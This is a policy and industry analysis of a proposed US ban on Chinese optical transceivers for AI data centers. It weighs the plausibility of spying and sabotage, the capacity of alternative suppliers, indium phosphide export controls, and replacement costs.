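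## Could a Chinese transceiver be used to spy on or disrupt a data center?

In principle, yes, but disrupting service is more plausible than stealing data or installing malware, the other two dangers that reportedly worry US officials. A transceiver is badly placed to do either of those, and encrypting the link would defeat most attempts. Disruption is easier because the module only has to stop working. Nobody seems to have published evidence of a Chinese manufacturer building a transceiver to do any of these things. China could also cause trouble by refusing to sell transceivers.

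### The public arguments

Supporters of a ban have explained little about how an attack would work. In a Reuters story carried by Aaj News, Divyansh Kaushik, an AI policy expert at the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies, said that transceivers "definitely pose a risk" and that the supply chain should be secure "from the get-go", but his quoted remarks don't describe a mechanism. The House Select Committee on China objects to Innolight because it is on the Pentagon's 1260H list, which is an argument about the company, not the device. The worry is still reasonable, because a 2017 Chinese law requires companies to assist state intelligence work and no customer can take apart millions of modules to check them.

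The sponsors of the Senate bill, S.5548, come closest to naming a mechanism. They note that advanced transceivers can contain reprogrammable firmware and call the resulting risks "potential", according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's summary of their press release. Supporters also think Beijing could use the modules to disrupt access to American AI tools and cloud services, according to the Reuters report on AsiaOne.

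Cignal AI disagrees and sees "no bona fide security risk", because a transceiver only converts signals, can't store or analyze traffic at the speeds it carries, and has no management connection to the outside. The equipment it plugs into, which is not Chinese, manages it. Cignal AI adds that hyperscalers often encrypt the link anyway.

The Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily replies in *U.S. Targets Chinese Optical Transceivers at Its Own Risk* (2026) that Washington has offered no evidence, and US officials have presented none publicly. In *With FCC ban on new Chinese-made optical transceivers for DCs likely*, Schuman (2026) reports that analysts and consultants outside the government called the concern hypothetical but valid, though they disagreed about how seriously to take it.

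### What an ordinary module can reach

A transceiver exchanges information in three ways: through the high-speed contacts that carry traffic to and from the switch, through the fiber, and over a slow management bus. The switch uses the bus to read the module's identity, temperature and laser power. The bus typically carries up to about a megabit a second, roughly a millionth of what an 800G module carries over fiber.

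Huawei's telecom equipment differs from an ordinary transceiver because engineers manage it remotely through its own software. Such software is often vulnerable. The security company Quarkslab found that some of the boxes internet providers use to run customers' fiber lines were vulnerable, and warned that they might have exposed whole networks. *Security Testing of Optical Networking Equipment*, a project description from the Swedish university KTH, explains that equipment operators can manage and upgrade remotely relies on complex software, which has bugs. Cignal AI is right that an ordinary transceiver gives an attacker much less to exploit.

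A transceiver's firmware can be rewritten, as the senators fear, so that manufacturers can fix bugs after delivery. But updates normally go through the switch, so Innolight can't send one directly to a module in Virginia. Hostile firmware would have to be in the module when it left the factory, arrive in an update that the operator trusted, or come from someone who had already broken into the switch. An intruder who controlled the switch might also be able to install hostile firmware on an American module.

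The firmware also has limited access to the traffic because it runs mainly on the small controller chip, which doesn't handle the data. The data passes through the DSP, which the large Chinese makers buy from American companies. An ordinary DSP doesn't identify which bits belong to which message.

Switches check the modules that technicians plug in, but the check provides weak security. According to the *SFP Compatibility Guide* from LINK-PP, a module seller, the switch compares the identity stored in the module with a list of approved products and may log a warning or disable the port. Switch makers use the check largely to keep customers from buying other companies' modules. Anyone can buy tools to change the stored identity. Reveltronics, for example, sells adapters for reading and writing the internal memory of many types of module, including the OSFP format common at 800G. Rewriting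 the identity doesn't replace the firmware, but it means that a familiar name in the switch's records doesn't show which firmware the module runs.

### Modules with a computer inside

A module built for spying could differ from the ordinary one Cignal AI describes. Engineers have already put small computers inside transceivers for legitimate purposes.

*Ghost in the ethernet optic* (benjojo, 2022) describes a transceiver with a built-in computer, which a network engineer bought for about $150 from Plumspace, a Russian company that sells them openly. It held a processor, 512 megabytes of memory and about four gigabytes of storage, and ran the Linux operating system. The engineer compared it to a first-generation Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobby computer. It had its own network address, so he could log in to it remotely, which an ordinary transceiver doesn't allow. With the right software, it could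 also copy traffic that matched chosen filters and send the copies to another machine.

The module was very slow for an AI cluster. Its optical link ran at one gigabit a second, and its internal computer could handle only an eighth of that. An encrypted connection that benjojo set up on it ran at roughly 3 to 10 megabits a second, depending on the direction. The module was also noticeably longer than a standard one, and its case reached 55 to 60°C.

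*FlexSFP* (Tulumello, Rivitti and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer, faster and more compact prototype, with a programmable chip in a module format that normally carries 10 gigabits a second. The researchers want to add functions such as firewalls and traffic monitoring to old switches without replacing them, and aim to stay within the 1 to 3 watts that a standard module of this type uses. A simple program for translating network addresses took up 16% of the chip's logic, leaving most of it free for other functions. They also plan to let operators load new programs over the network, which would give the module the outside management connection that Cignal AI says transceivers lack.

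None of this shows that a manufacturer could hide the same functions in an 800G module. That module carries 80 times as much data as the FlexSFP format and 800 times as much as the Plumspace one, in a case already full of hot parts. Tulumello and colleagues left the power and heat limits of faster formats for future work. A spy chip would have to pick out the useful parts of a very fast stream, even if it didn't process everything. A customer who opened the module could also discover the extra chip.

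### Stealing data

To steal data, a module would have to recognize something valuable, copy it and get it out of the building.

A transceiver couldn't store all of a link's traffic for later. The Plumspace module had about two gigabytes of free storage, which an 800G link would fill in 0.02 seconds. A spying module would have to copy a small part of the traffic and send it out as it arrived.

Data theft could still do harm even if the data left slowly. An AI model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Copying it at 10 megabits a second, roughly the top speed of benjojo's connection, would take just over nine days. Passwords and encryption keys are small enough that even the management bus could carry them in moments.

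Capturing useful information is harder. In an AI cluster, a module at a network card carries the traffic of one GPU among thousands, and most of that traffic consists of intermediate results from a calculation. Ethernet also splits the data into tiny pieces and distributes them across the module's parallel lanes, so a chip that monitored only one lane would collect disconnected fragments.

To send data to Beijing, a module would have to insert its own packets into the traffic and rely on the operator's switches and firewalls to pass them to the internet. Operators can monitor outgoing traffic, and they can build the network between GPUs with no route to the internet. Fierce Network, which interviewed two networking vendors about the ban, noted that taking data out through a transceiver isn't very easy.

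A spy could in theory use radio to bypass the firewall. *Reflecthernet* (2026) describes an implant in a copper network cable that changes how the cable reflects a radio beam, so that someone nearby can read the traffic from the reflection. The researchers recovered nearly all the data from three meters away in an office. However, the cable carried only 125 million symbols a second, while each lane of a typical 800G module carries about 50 billion, or 400 times as many. The spy would also need radio equipment within a few meters of the right rack in a guarded building.

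### What encryption would stop

MACsec is a standard for encrypting Ethernet links. The switch or network card encrypts each packet before passing it to the module, which never receives the key, and the machine at the other end of the link decrypts it. That machine also checks a code attached to the packet and discards the packet if anyone has altered or forged it. A spying module could record only the hardware addresses at the front of each packet and the amount and timing of the traffic.

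This is a strong defense because it doesn't depend on trusting the module. It works equally well against a Chinese transceiver, an American one that somebody has tampered with, and a tap on the fiber.

Cignal AI writes that hyperscalers specify MACsec encryption "in many cases", but it doesn't give a share or say whether this includes the links inside AI clusters. MACsec also works only on Ethernet, and many NVIDIA clusters use InfiniBand instead. Operators can encrypt data in software before it reaches the network, but doing so for all the traffic between GPUs could slow down the work. Encryption inside the transceiver wouldn't protect against a compromised transceiver, because the module would handle the data before it was encrypted.

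Cignal AI's argument therefore works for encrypted links but is incomplete for unencrypted ones. On an unencrypted link, security depends on the module being unable to read the traffic or send it out, which is very likely but harder to guarantee.

### Installing malware

"Installing malware" could mean putting hostile code in the module itself or using the module to infect other machines. The first is fairly easy for the manufacturer but does little harm unless the code can do something useful to an attacker, such as turning off the laser.

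To infect a switch, the module would have to exploit a flaw in the switch's software. The switch reads the module's responses over the management bus, and badly written software can mishandle an unexpected response. But the responses are short and follow a standard format, so they are relatively easy to check. An operator that learned of such a flaw could fix the switch without replacing any modules.

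A hostile module could also send forged packets to a server through the main channel, if it could generate its own traffic. Tulumello and colleagues envision a version of their module that does this, and the Plumspace module has a feature for answering some messages addressed to another machine, though benjojo couldn't get it to work properly. To infect the server, the module would still need a flaw in the server's software, and with MACsec the receiving machine would discard the forged packets.

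Malware in a module could be hard to remove, because reinstalling the switch's software wouldn't necessarily change the module's firmware. *Module Firmware*, an entry in the widely used MITRE ATT&CK catalog of hacking techniques, warns that hostile firmware in a plug-in part of an industrial control system can provide lasting access to other devices. Its example is an Ethernet card, which may have its own processor, memory and operating system. An ordinary transceiver is far simpler, so the warning applies more to modules like FlexSFP.

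### Disrupting service

Disruption is the most plausible of the three attacks, because the module doesn't need to read any data or contact anyone. Hostile firmware could turn off the laser, which would cut the link whether or not the traffic was encrypted.

Cignal AI hardly addresses this risk. Its points about storage, analysis and encryption concern data theft. Only its point about the lack of an outside connection is relevant, because without one Beijing has no easy way to trigger a disruption. The manufacturer could build in a timer, but it would have to set the date years in advance, without knowing when a crisis would come. A module triggered by a signal hidden in the traffic would need to be able to read that traffic, which is difficult.

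A successful attack could do severe damage. A site with 100,000 GPUs has around 400,000 modules, at four per GPU. If half were Chinese and all of them failed together, replacing those 200,000 modules at 15 minutes each would take 50,000 hours, or about three weeks with 100 technicians on duty day and night. The site would also need 200,000 spares, which no operator is likely to keep. Even a few broken links can interrupt a whole training run.

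This is close to the worst case. If the controllers still responded, the operator might be able to reload clean firmware instead of replacing the modules. Mixing suppliers would also help if the operator arranged them so that the network could run without the Chinese modules.

Innolight has a strong commercial reason not to take part in spying or sabotage, because its American customers would leave as soon as they discovered either. But Beijing might care less about Innolight's sales in a war, when the trade would probably stop anyway.

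### Is there a known case?

There seems to be no public case of a manufacturer, Chinese or otherwise, shipping a transceiver rigged for spying or sabotage. There is precedent for governments tampering with other network equipment, and the best-known alleged case involves the US National Security Agency. *Interdiction in Practice* (2019), a study of tampering with a secure USB drive, recounts the claim, based on Edward Snowden's leaks, that the agency intercepted equipment during shipment to install backdoors. The journalist Glenn Greenwald wrote that this included altering firmware in Cisco routers. A router reads and directs traffic, so it is a much better place for a backdoor than a transceiver.

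The paper also identifies tampering by the original manufacturer as a concern, because altered hardware can defeat the encryption and other protections that depend on it. This risk is easier to defend against with transceivers than with most hardware, because MACsec encryption runs on a different company's chip, in the switch or network card.

The lack of a public case is only moderately reassuring. There seems to be no published independent study of the firmware in Innolight's or Eoptolink's fast modules, so outsiders may not have looked hard. Hyperscalers test modules before buying them in bulk, but tests of speed and reliability wouldn't necessarily find code that stays inactive. The government may also have classified evidence. If so, it could describe the kind of flaw without revealing how it found it, which would do more to settle the dispute than anything the ban's supporters have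 said so far.

### Leverage without tampering

The better argument for reducing Chinese supply is that a supplier that can stop deliveries has power over its customers, even if none of its modules are compromised. This is the main concern in the Foundation for American Innovation's paper, which calls transceivers China's "hidden point of leverage" and points out that energy providers and phone companies, as well as AI companies, rely on them. The two vendors who spoke to Fierce Network guessed that the government's real aim was to remove this chokepoint.

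Unlike sabotage of modules already in use, a cutoff would affect only future deliveries. Existing data centers would keep working at first, but new sites would soon run short of modules, leaving their expensive chips idle, and older sites would eventually run out of spares.

A cutoff would also be much easier for Beijing. It requires no secret engineering, and officials can tighten or relax it during negotiations. China used its control of rare earths this way in 2025.

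But the US also has leverage, because the leading Chinese makers depend on American buyers. A long cutoff would ruin their business and help their rivals grow. A ban on exports from China also wouldn't directly stop shipments from Innolight's factory in Thailand, although Beijing could pressure the parent company or withhold parts.

Cignal AI calls the situation "mutually assured destruction" and thinks the United States is in the weaker position, because other manufacturers also need Chinese materials. Buying modules from an American company therefore wouldn't completely remove the dependence on China.

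### Which risks would the ban reduce?

A ban on new models would do little to prevent spying or sabotage for several years. *Chinese Optical Transceiver Ban*, a guide from the parts distributor Fusion Worldwide, explains that adding equipment to the Covered List doesn't require anyone to remove what they have installed. Operators could probably also keep buying already approved models, so if Innolight's current 800G module contained hostile firmware, new copies would keep arriving. Schuman expects buyers to stock up before the restrictions start, which would add to the number in use.

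If the FCC allowed firmware updates, as it does for other listed products, Chinese companies could keep supplying new code for installed modules, which is what worries the senators. If it blocked updates, those modules would keep any bugs they already have.

Chinese agents might also be able to tamper with exempt American modules, because Coherent, a US supplier, does some of its manufacturing in China, according to Cignal AI.

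The ban is better suited to the problem of dependence. It would steer orders for each new generation to other suppliers and give them a reason to expand. But buyers would still rely on Chinese companies for spares and older models during the transition, and the ban might provoke the supply cutoff it is meant to guard against. The Chinese embassy told Reuters that China would take "all necessary measures" if a US action materially harmed its interests.

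Other measures would deal with some of the risks more directly:

| Measure | Data theft and forged traffic | Deliberate failure | Supply cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on all new Chinese models | Less risk as old modules wear out | Less risk as old modules wear out | Less dependence over several years, but a risk of retaliation |
| Ban on Chinese 3.2T modules only | Almost no effect before 2028 | Almost no effect before 2028 | Less dependence on the next generation |
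| Encryption on every link | Stops most attempts, including by installed modules | No effect | No effect |
| Independent firmware checks | Some protection, but not against hidden chips | Some protection | No effect |
| A limit on any one country's share of a site's modules | Fewer suspect modules | Less damage | Less damage |

Encryption would be the most useful response to spying, because it would protect links that already have Chinese modules. It would require some extra equipment and power, and operators of InfiniBand networks would need another method. The Senate bill would also address espionage better than a general ban, since it focuses on the government systems a foreign spy would most want to reach.

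## Could other makers replace the Chinese supply, and how soon?

Other makers could probably replace the Chinese supply eventually, but not all of it before 2028. They have little spare capacity now and will need most of the capacity they are adding just to keep up with demand. A ban that exempted approved models would give them more time, because Chinese sales would shrink gradually.

By the earlier estimates, Chinese companies sold American buyers about $2.3 billion of data center optics in the first quarter of 2026, while all other suppliers sold $3.1 billion worldwide. Those suppliers would have to increase their sales by about three-quarters to replace the Chinese products. The gap has probably widened since. Innolight's revenue rose from 19.5 billion yuan in the first quarter to 27.8 billion ($4.17 billion) in the third, according to DIGITIMES's *Zhongji InnoLight revenue and profit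 more than double in 3Q26* (2026). Its main customers have already placed orders for nearly all of 2027, according to an article from the Chinese news site 观察者网, carried by 凤凰网.

### The alternatives

| Company | Latest quarterly revenue, or role | Where it manufactures | Main expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent | $2.37 billion, all products | Partly in China | Expects a $4 billion quarter by fiscal 2028 |
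| Lumentum | $1.01 billion, all products | Outside China | Laser plant in North Carolina, in volume production from 2028 |
| Applied Optoelectronics (AOI) | $156 million, data center products | Texas, Taiwan and Ningbo in China | Over 1 million fast modules a month by the end of 2027 |
| Broadcom | Sells chips and lasers to module makers | – | None reported for modules |
| Fabrinet | Builds modules for NVIDIA and others | Thailand | Another building, with work starting in January 2027 |
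| Innolight, for comparison | $4.17 billion, all products | Mainland China, Thailand and Taiwan | About $2 billion from its share sale |

Coherent is the largest alternative, with about 17% of world revenue from data center transceivers in 2025, according to Counterpoint Research. *Coherent Sheds 12% After Q1 2027 Earnings Hit EDGAR* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports total quarterly revenue of $2.37 billion, which overstates the company's size in this market because it includes sales of industrial equipment. In the previous quarter, data center and communications products brought in about $1.6 billion of Coherent's $2.05 billion in revenue, according to 李 in *光通信巨头Coherent业绩与指引全面超预期，称新财年需求异常强劲，盘后仍跳水*.

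*Coherent Now Sees Growth Above 60% and Its First $4 Billion Quarter* (Ehsan, 2026) reports the $4 billion target. Coherent's fiscal 2028 ends in June 2028, so the company would add about $1.6 billion in quarterly sales in under two years. Innolight added half that, about $0.8 billion, between its second and third quarters of 2026. Coherent's target would mean growth of 69%, while the whole market grows 83% between 2026 and 2028 in the Frost & Sullivan forecasts. If both are right, Coherent would roughly keep its share and take little from Innolight.

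Lumentum is mainly a parts supplier. Components brought in $2.0 billion of its $3.0 billion revenue in the fiscal year to June 2026, according to Semiconductor Today's *Lumentum’s quarterly revenue more than doubles year-on-year to over $1bn*. Counterpoint puts its share of finished-module revenue at about 6%. Lumentum once left the module business and only recently returned by buying Cloud Light, according to Cignal AI. Its largest announced expansion is also for parts. It is converting a North Carolina factory, which it bought from the chipmaker Qorvo in March 2026, to make indium phosphide lasers, 观察者网 reports.

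AOI, based in Texas, is growing faster than either, but from a much smaller base. Its data center sales in the first quarter were $81 million, or 3% of Innolight's $2.6 billion, according to Cignal AI. They reached $155.6 million in the third quarter, up from $43.9 million a year earlier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Applied Optoelectronics (AAOI) Returns to GAAP Profit on AI Transceiver Surge* (2026).

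AOI's reported capacity is much larger than its sales. In early November it could make nearly 330,000 modules of 800G and 1.6T a month, according to 观察者网. Its third-quarter sales come to about 135,000 modules a month across all speeds, at the rough average price of $385 used earlier. The difference is partly because AOI added capacity late in the quarter, and a new production line also takes time to fill.

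The company has already lowered its target for the end of 2026. In August it expected to be able to make 650,000 modules a month by then, according to 钛媒体's *应用光电计划大幅扩产* (2026). By November the target was "over 500,000", which still required a 50% increase in eight weeks. But it raised its target for the end of 2027 from 930,000 to over a million. That would be about 60% of what Innolight's factories outside mainland China could make in 2025, although Innolight's total includes slower modules.

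Only about 30% of AOI's planned output in 2027 would come from Texas, and the rest would come from factories elsewhere, including Ningbo in China. A rule based on the place of assembly could therefore bar some of AOI's modules, even though AOI is an American company that is supposed to benefit from the ban.

Broadcom is an unlikely replacement for Innolight. It sells lasers and signal chips to module makers, and Cignal AI writes that Broadcom, Coherent and Lumentum earn their best margins on such parts and don't want to manufacture modules. This view fits Broadcom, but it is surely too strong for Coherent, the second-largest seller of modules.

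Contract manufacturers, by contrast, know how to assemble modules in volume and would welcome the work. Fabrinet already earns revenue from production lines in its Building 10 in Chonburi, Thailand, and plans to start construction of Building 11 in January. But according to Cignal AI, Fabrinet said on a recent earnings call that widespread shortages were keeping its shipments below demand. Sanmina and Jabil, two larger electronics manufacturers, could also gain. All three would have to invest heavily and trust Washington not to reverse the ban six months later. Cignal AI thinks experience gives them little reason for that trust.

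None of these companies seems to have much capacity to spare. AOI's customers will want more than it can make until mid-2027, according to Quartr's *Applied Optoelectronics (AAOI) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026). Coherent sees no clear risk of oversupply before 2028, according to 财新网's *Coherent数据中心业务营收增79% 预计光模块需求持续增长* (2026). Their sales growth supports these claims, though companies like to tell investors that demand is strong.

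### Capacity announced since August

Companies have announced some new capacity since Reuters revealed the draft, but none of it approaches Innolight's scale. In October the American company Starman and Taiwan's Gemtek said they would invest $45 million in a joint venture to make 800G and 1.6T modules in the United States. They expect to need at least half a year to begin mass production, so it would start in spring 2027 at the earliest. AOI announced in February that it would spend up to $300 million on its Texas expansion, but Texas would still supply less than a third of the company's output.

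AOI also signed an agreement in October with an existing cloud customer, which will buy at least 10% of its 1.6T modules from AOI from June 2026 to May 2029, provided AOI can supply them. Applied Optoelectronics' *AOI Announces Multi-Year Long-Term Agreement with Tier-1 Hyperscale Datacenter Customer* (2026), published on 24 November, reports a multi-year agreement with a leading data center operator. This could be a second deal or the formal announcement of the first. Long contracts help AOI pay for factories, but the 10% minimum shows that a large buyer is cautious about committing to a smaller supplier.

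TrendForce estimated in February that Google would need over six million modules of 800G or faster in 2026 and would order nearly 80% of them from Innolight and Eoptolink. Its orders from those two companies would average about 400,000 modules a month, more than AOI's entire capacity in November.

On 2 November Marvell announced a plan to buy Lumentum for about $115 billion. It would combine Marvell's signal chips with Lumentum's lasers and modules, which might shorten development. The deal alone would not add a factory, and the companies don't expect to complete it until the first half of 2028.

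### Lasers or assembly?

Cignal AI thinks the hardest part of the supply chain to expand is module manufacturing, which includes assembly, testing and factory capacity that customers have approved. Most high-end lasers come from outside China, and their makers are already adding capacity. Counterpoint largely agrees, writing that Coherent and Lumentum have advanced designs but lack the cleanrooms, automated packaging lines and production yields to take over Innolight's and Eoptolink's volume.

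According to 第一财经, carried by 凤凰网, some Chinese market commentators instead think the main obstacle to making more 1.6T modules is a severe shortage of 200-gigabit EMLs, which are lasers with built-in modulators. Many institutions expect supply to fall 20 to 30% short of demand through 2026 and 2027.

Both can be right. A laser shortage limits how many modules the world can make, but it wouldn't by itself stop Coherent from making the modules that Innolight makes now, because a ban wouldn't change the number of lasers available worldwide. Lumentum could, in principle, send Coherent or Fabrinet the lasers it now sends to Innolight, once existing contracts allowed it. Assembly skill and approved production lines are much harder to move than lasers.

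A ban could make the laser shortage worse for some products. Innolight makes a growing share of its modules with silicon photonics, which uses plain lasers instead of EMLs. The contract manufacturers outside China depend heavily on EML designs, according to 第一财经. Replacing Innolight's silicon photonics modules with EML modules from those manufacturers would therefore increase demand for EMLs, the scarcest part.

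New American factories also face shortages of electrical equipment and trained staff. AOI rented a building next to its headquarters in Sugar Land and planned to move existing module lines there in December, to make room for lasers at the main site. The new lines that were to follow will be months late because transformers and cables haven't arrived. AOI's finance chief said data centers are competing for the same equipment. One study expects the US photonics industry to need about 42,000 more technicians by 2030, which would take roughly 100 additional training programs.

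After the internet bubble burst in 2000, American optics companies such as Finisar and JDSU moved manufacturing to Asia to save money. Many US and Japanese suppliers had left the transceiver business by 2020. Meanwhile, Innolight and Eoptolink developed products with American cloud companies and built up the workforce and network of local suppliers that their rivals now lack.

### What it takes to qualify a supplier

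Before a cloud company orders a million modules from a new production line, it has to qualify the line, which means confirming that the modules meet its specifications and that the factory can keep making them to the same standard.

According to 观察者网's summary of Lumentum's annual report, some customers buy only a few samples until the production line has passed qualification, so the manufacturer has to pay for equipment and staff first and wait for the large orders. Moving a product that already sells well to another factory or contract manufacturer can mean qualifying it again. The operator then has to check that the modules work reliably with its own switches and software.

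Quick substitutions are difficult because modules have to be qualified again. If Chinese assembly were banned, AOI couldn't ship its Ningbo equipment to Texas and resume deliveries the next week. Switch makers can also limit substitutions by approving only their own modules. To address this, the draft Senate bill on sensitive government systems would have agencies allow for compliant modules from third parties.

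Qualification has no standard length, but AOI's experience gives some idea. In November 2025 the company was in the "final stages" of qualifying its 800G modules with several customers and expected meaningful shipments by year-end, according to Converge Digest's *AOI Boosts Q3 Revenue 82%, Targets 100K 800G Units Monthly by Year-End* (2025). Three quarters later its data center sales were still under 4% of Innolight's revenue. AOI already had customers and factories when it started, so a newcomer would presumably need longer. Starman and Gemtek's six months is therefore better understood as the time needed to start a line than the time needed to win a large order.

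Cignal AI agrees that cloud companies can't change suppliers easily, but thinks the bigger problem is that factories outside China couldn't make enough modules even if every buyer approved every alternative immediately.

### Twelve months or a decade?

Public estimates of how long replacement would take differ widely:

| Estimate | Who gives it | What it refers to | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not within 12 to 24 months | Counterpoint Research | Western makers absorbing Innolight's and Eoptolink's volume | Sells market research to technology companies |
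| "Years" | Cignal AI | Fabrinet replacing Innolight, Eoptolink and HG Genuine | Sells research on the optics industry |
| Up to a decade | Executives from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and other companies | US firms complying with a ban | Lobbying against the ban |

Counterpoint's and Cignal AI's estimates are compatible, because Counterpoint gives only a minimum and Cignal AI doesn't specify how many "years" it means. Both firms have customers who would prefer to avoid disruption, and Cignal AI was openly skeptical of the ban, but neither has as direct a stake as the executives. Both estimates also consider the loss of the whole Chinese supply, but the draft, as Reuters described it, would probably leave approved models on sale.

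The decade figure comes from two people who described the executives' meeting with White House officials to Reuters, in a story carried by AsiaOne. Their account doesn't cover what compliance would involve. Removing every Chinese part from the supply chain might take that long, but the reported ban wouldn't require it.

A decade looks too long an estimate for replacing finished modules. Between 2024 and early 2026, Innolight went from having most of its capacity in mainland China to having most of it overseas, which shows how quickly a capable company can build. Coherent and Fabrinet can't copy Innolight's methods as Innolight could, but they are also experienced manufacturers.

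Replacing most of the Chinese volume seems more likely to take two to four years from a firm decision. Two years would be enough to build and qualify a first round of factories, and several announced expansions are due around 2028. Four years allows for the market's growth, which will absorb much of that first round's output. This estimate assumes that makers believe the ban will last and that China doesn't cut off the materials they need. If officials bar only 3.2T modules, other makers would have until about 2028 before buyers lost a Chinese product they actually use. Coherent showed a 3.2T plug-in module in September, while Innolight is already sending samples of some next-generation products to important customers.

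### Indium phosphide

Chinese and Western module makers depend on each other. Innolight relies on American signal chips and on American and Japanese lasers. The makers of those lasers need indium phosphide, and China has controlled its export since February 2025.

Manufacturers build the lasers in layers on a substrate, a thin polished disc cut from an indium phosphide crystal. Three companies make most of these substrates. Japan's Sumitomo Electric and the American-listed AXT make almost 80%, and Japan's JX Advanced Metals makes about 10%, according to *China's control over indium phosphide exports threatens AI data centre rollout* (Chen and Mo, Reuters, 2026). AXT is the smaller of the first two, so its share must be under 40%. It makes most of its substrates in China and needs a Chinese permit to export them.

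According to *The Material Crunch* (Zhou, 2026), the controls also cover trimethylindium and triethylindium, two chemicals used to grow the laser's layers, along with the related production technology. China produced 70% of the world's indium in 2024, so even a Japanese substrate maker may depend on Chinese metal.

AXT's Chinese subsidiary received its first export permits only in June 2025, four months after the controls began. In May 2026 the company still called permits its biggest challenge and had a large backlog of orders. The price of a six-inch wafer has risen 250% since the controls began, to $5,000. AXT's delays have also disrupted two Taiwanese suppliers, VPEC and LandMark. Lumentum is sold out through 2028 despite quadrupling its output, according to an analyst at SemiAnalysis.

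Coherent's chief executive, Jim Anderson, raised the permit delays when he traveled to China with President Trump's delegation in May. Beijing began approving a new batch of substrate exports late that month, but suppliers described the relief as limited in Han's *China's InP export relief falls short, suppliers race to secure 2027 supply* (2026). In June, Chinese authorities were preparing to check exports of indium itself more closely, according to The News International's *China tightens Indium exports checks amid rising AI demand* (2026).

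American companies are responding partly by relying more on AXT. In June Coherent paid it about $22 million in advance for six-inch capacity that AXT is adding through 2028. Lumentum signed a six-year supply agreement in July, with a first deposit of $43.5 million. According to 观察者网, this AXT production is in Beijing, so the contracts reserve supply but don't remove the need for a Chinese permit.

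Coherent is also doubling its indium phosphide wafer capacity in Texas in 2026 and plans to more than double it again by the end of 2027. Reuters presents this as part of an effort by American companies to make their own substrates, but the added capacity may be for making lasers from substrates. In that case, Coherent will need more substrates from other companies, as its payment to AXT suggests.

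The supply of substrates from outside China will grow slowly. A new plant usually takes two to three years to start producing, and Sumitomo seems to use much of its output itself. LandMark signed a long-term supply contract with Sumitomo in April. The controls have not caused Sumitomo any production problems so far.

### What else could Beijing do?

Beijing has threatened retaliation in general terms. In November the Chinese embassy told Reuters that China would "do what is necessary" to defend its companies' rights, much as it had said in August. China has taken one step directly related to the FCC, an August ban on dealings with the American testing company Compliance Testing LLC, but this has little effect on the supply of optical parts. The American executives warned White House officials about the much more serious risk of a complete ban on indium phosphide exports.

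A complete Chinese ban on substrate exports would also hurt China's own module makers, because Lumentum, Coherent and Mitsubishi would have fewer substrates and so make fewer lasers for Innolight and Eoptolink. Beijing could limit the damage by instead slowing export permits for chosen customers. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm Albright Stonebridge Group expects this kind of pressure. He told Reuters that Beijing can "slow or condition" exports of materials without blocking finished modules.

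China is becoming better able to absorb the damage. Yunnan Germanium is spending 189 million yuan ($28 million) to raise its capacity to 450,000 indium phosphide wafers a year, and Guangdong Xiandao, another Chinese company, has started a project to produce 40 tons of crystals a year. If Chinese laser makers also meet Beijing's target of supplying 45% of high-end EMLs by 2028, Innolight will depend less on foreign lasers while American module makers are trying to expand.

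Beijing could restrict other materials too. Cignal AI points out that rare-earth controls could cut off the supply of optical isolators, small parts that stop light from reflecting back into the laser. China has also slowed exports of germanium and quartz to Taiwan, which threatens optical suppliers there, according to Tom's Hardware's *China strategically slows exports of critical materials used in semiconductor fabrication*.

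Washington could answer by blocking sales of Broadcom's and Marvell's signal chips to Chinese module makers. This would hurt Innolight more than almost anything else, but it would also cut off most of the fast Chinese modules bound for American data centers. The threat would be more credible once American operators could buy enough modules elsewhere.

### Would co-packaged optics help?

Co-packaged optics don't use plug-in modules, so they could eventually reduce the need for Chinese module assembly and weaken Innolight's main advantage. NVIDIA already sells co-packaged switches, and Marvell bought the startup Celestial AI partly for its work on optical connections.

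Co-packaged optics wouldn't solve the materials problem, because they still need optical chips. According to Zhou, more than half of the optical chips used in modules and co-packaged products start from indium phosphide substrates. Many co-packaged designs also need separate plug-in lasers, some of which are assembled in China.

Co-packaged optics would not help soon either. Frost & Sullivan expects $1.8 billion of co-packaged sales in 2027, less than Innolight now earns in two months. Google has reportedly ordered 12 million units of the rival near-packaged design from Innolight and Eoptolink. If so, that design could preserve China's lead. Co-packaged optics would help most under a ban limited to 3.2T, because the first products at that speed will probably be co-packaged and no Chinese company yet supplies them in volume.

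## What would replacement cost operators and vendors?

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what a transceiver ban would cost. The closest estimate is from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a lobbying group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. CCIA (2026) puts the cost of the FCC's 2026 Covered List actions at $5.3 billion over five years, or about $7.7 billion if the agency also adopts its proposed rules. The FCC estimates $489 million, but only for the rules it adopted on 22 July.

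CCIA's *The Supply Chain Costs of the FCC's 2026 Covered List Regime* covers routers, drones, inverters and robots, so its totals don't apply to transceivers. It finds that letting companies keep producing in friendly countries would save $4.3 billion of the $4.4 billion it attributes to requiring domestic production. The same logic probably applies to transceivers, so a ban would cost far less if officials exempted Coherent's and Fabrinet's Asian factories promptly than if they did so after a delay.

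A ban could force American operators to remove modules they already own, pay more for new ones, or leave expensive chips idle while they wait for modules. The reported draft doesn't require any removal. Idle chips could cost operators much more than higher module prices.

### Removing installed modules

Removal should therefore cost nothing under either reported version of the ban. The cost is still worth estimating because China hawks in the administration want to avoid repeating the effort to remove Huawei's equipment from American phone networks.

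In 2020 phone companies told the FCC that replacing their Huawei and ZTE equipment would cost about $1.8 billion, and Congress provided $1.9 billion to reimburse the smaller ones. By 2022 the FCC had accepted claims worth $4.98 billion. The money covered only about 40% of most companies' costs, and Congress didn't authorize the remaining $3.08 billion until December 2024.

The FCC's total is 33 times as large as Cignal AI's estimate that only about $150 million of Huawei equipment was ever deployed in the United States. Part of the difference is that Cignal AI gives the value of the old equipment, while the FCC's program pays for removing and destroying it and building a replacement network, including new radios, software and tower crews. The program also covers ZTE equipment. Even so, $150 million seems low for everything Huawei sold to American phone companies. Cignal AI specializes in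 optical equipment, so it may have counted only that.

Transceivers would be much easier to replace than a phone network, because a technician can unplug one and plug in another without changing anything else. If the government did order operators to remove every Innolight module they had bought since January 2025, they would have to replace about 24 million. This estimate assumes a rough average price of $385 and US sales of roughly $9.4 billion by the end of September, which in turn assumes that Innolight kept earning about 62% of its revenue in the United States in 2026. At 15 minutes per module, the work would take about six million hours and cost $600 million at an assumed $100 an hour. The replacement modules would cost another $11.3 billion if their prices were 20% higher.

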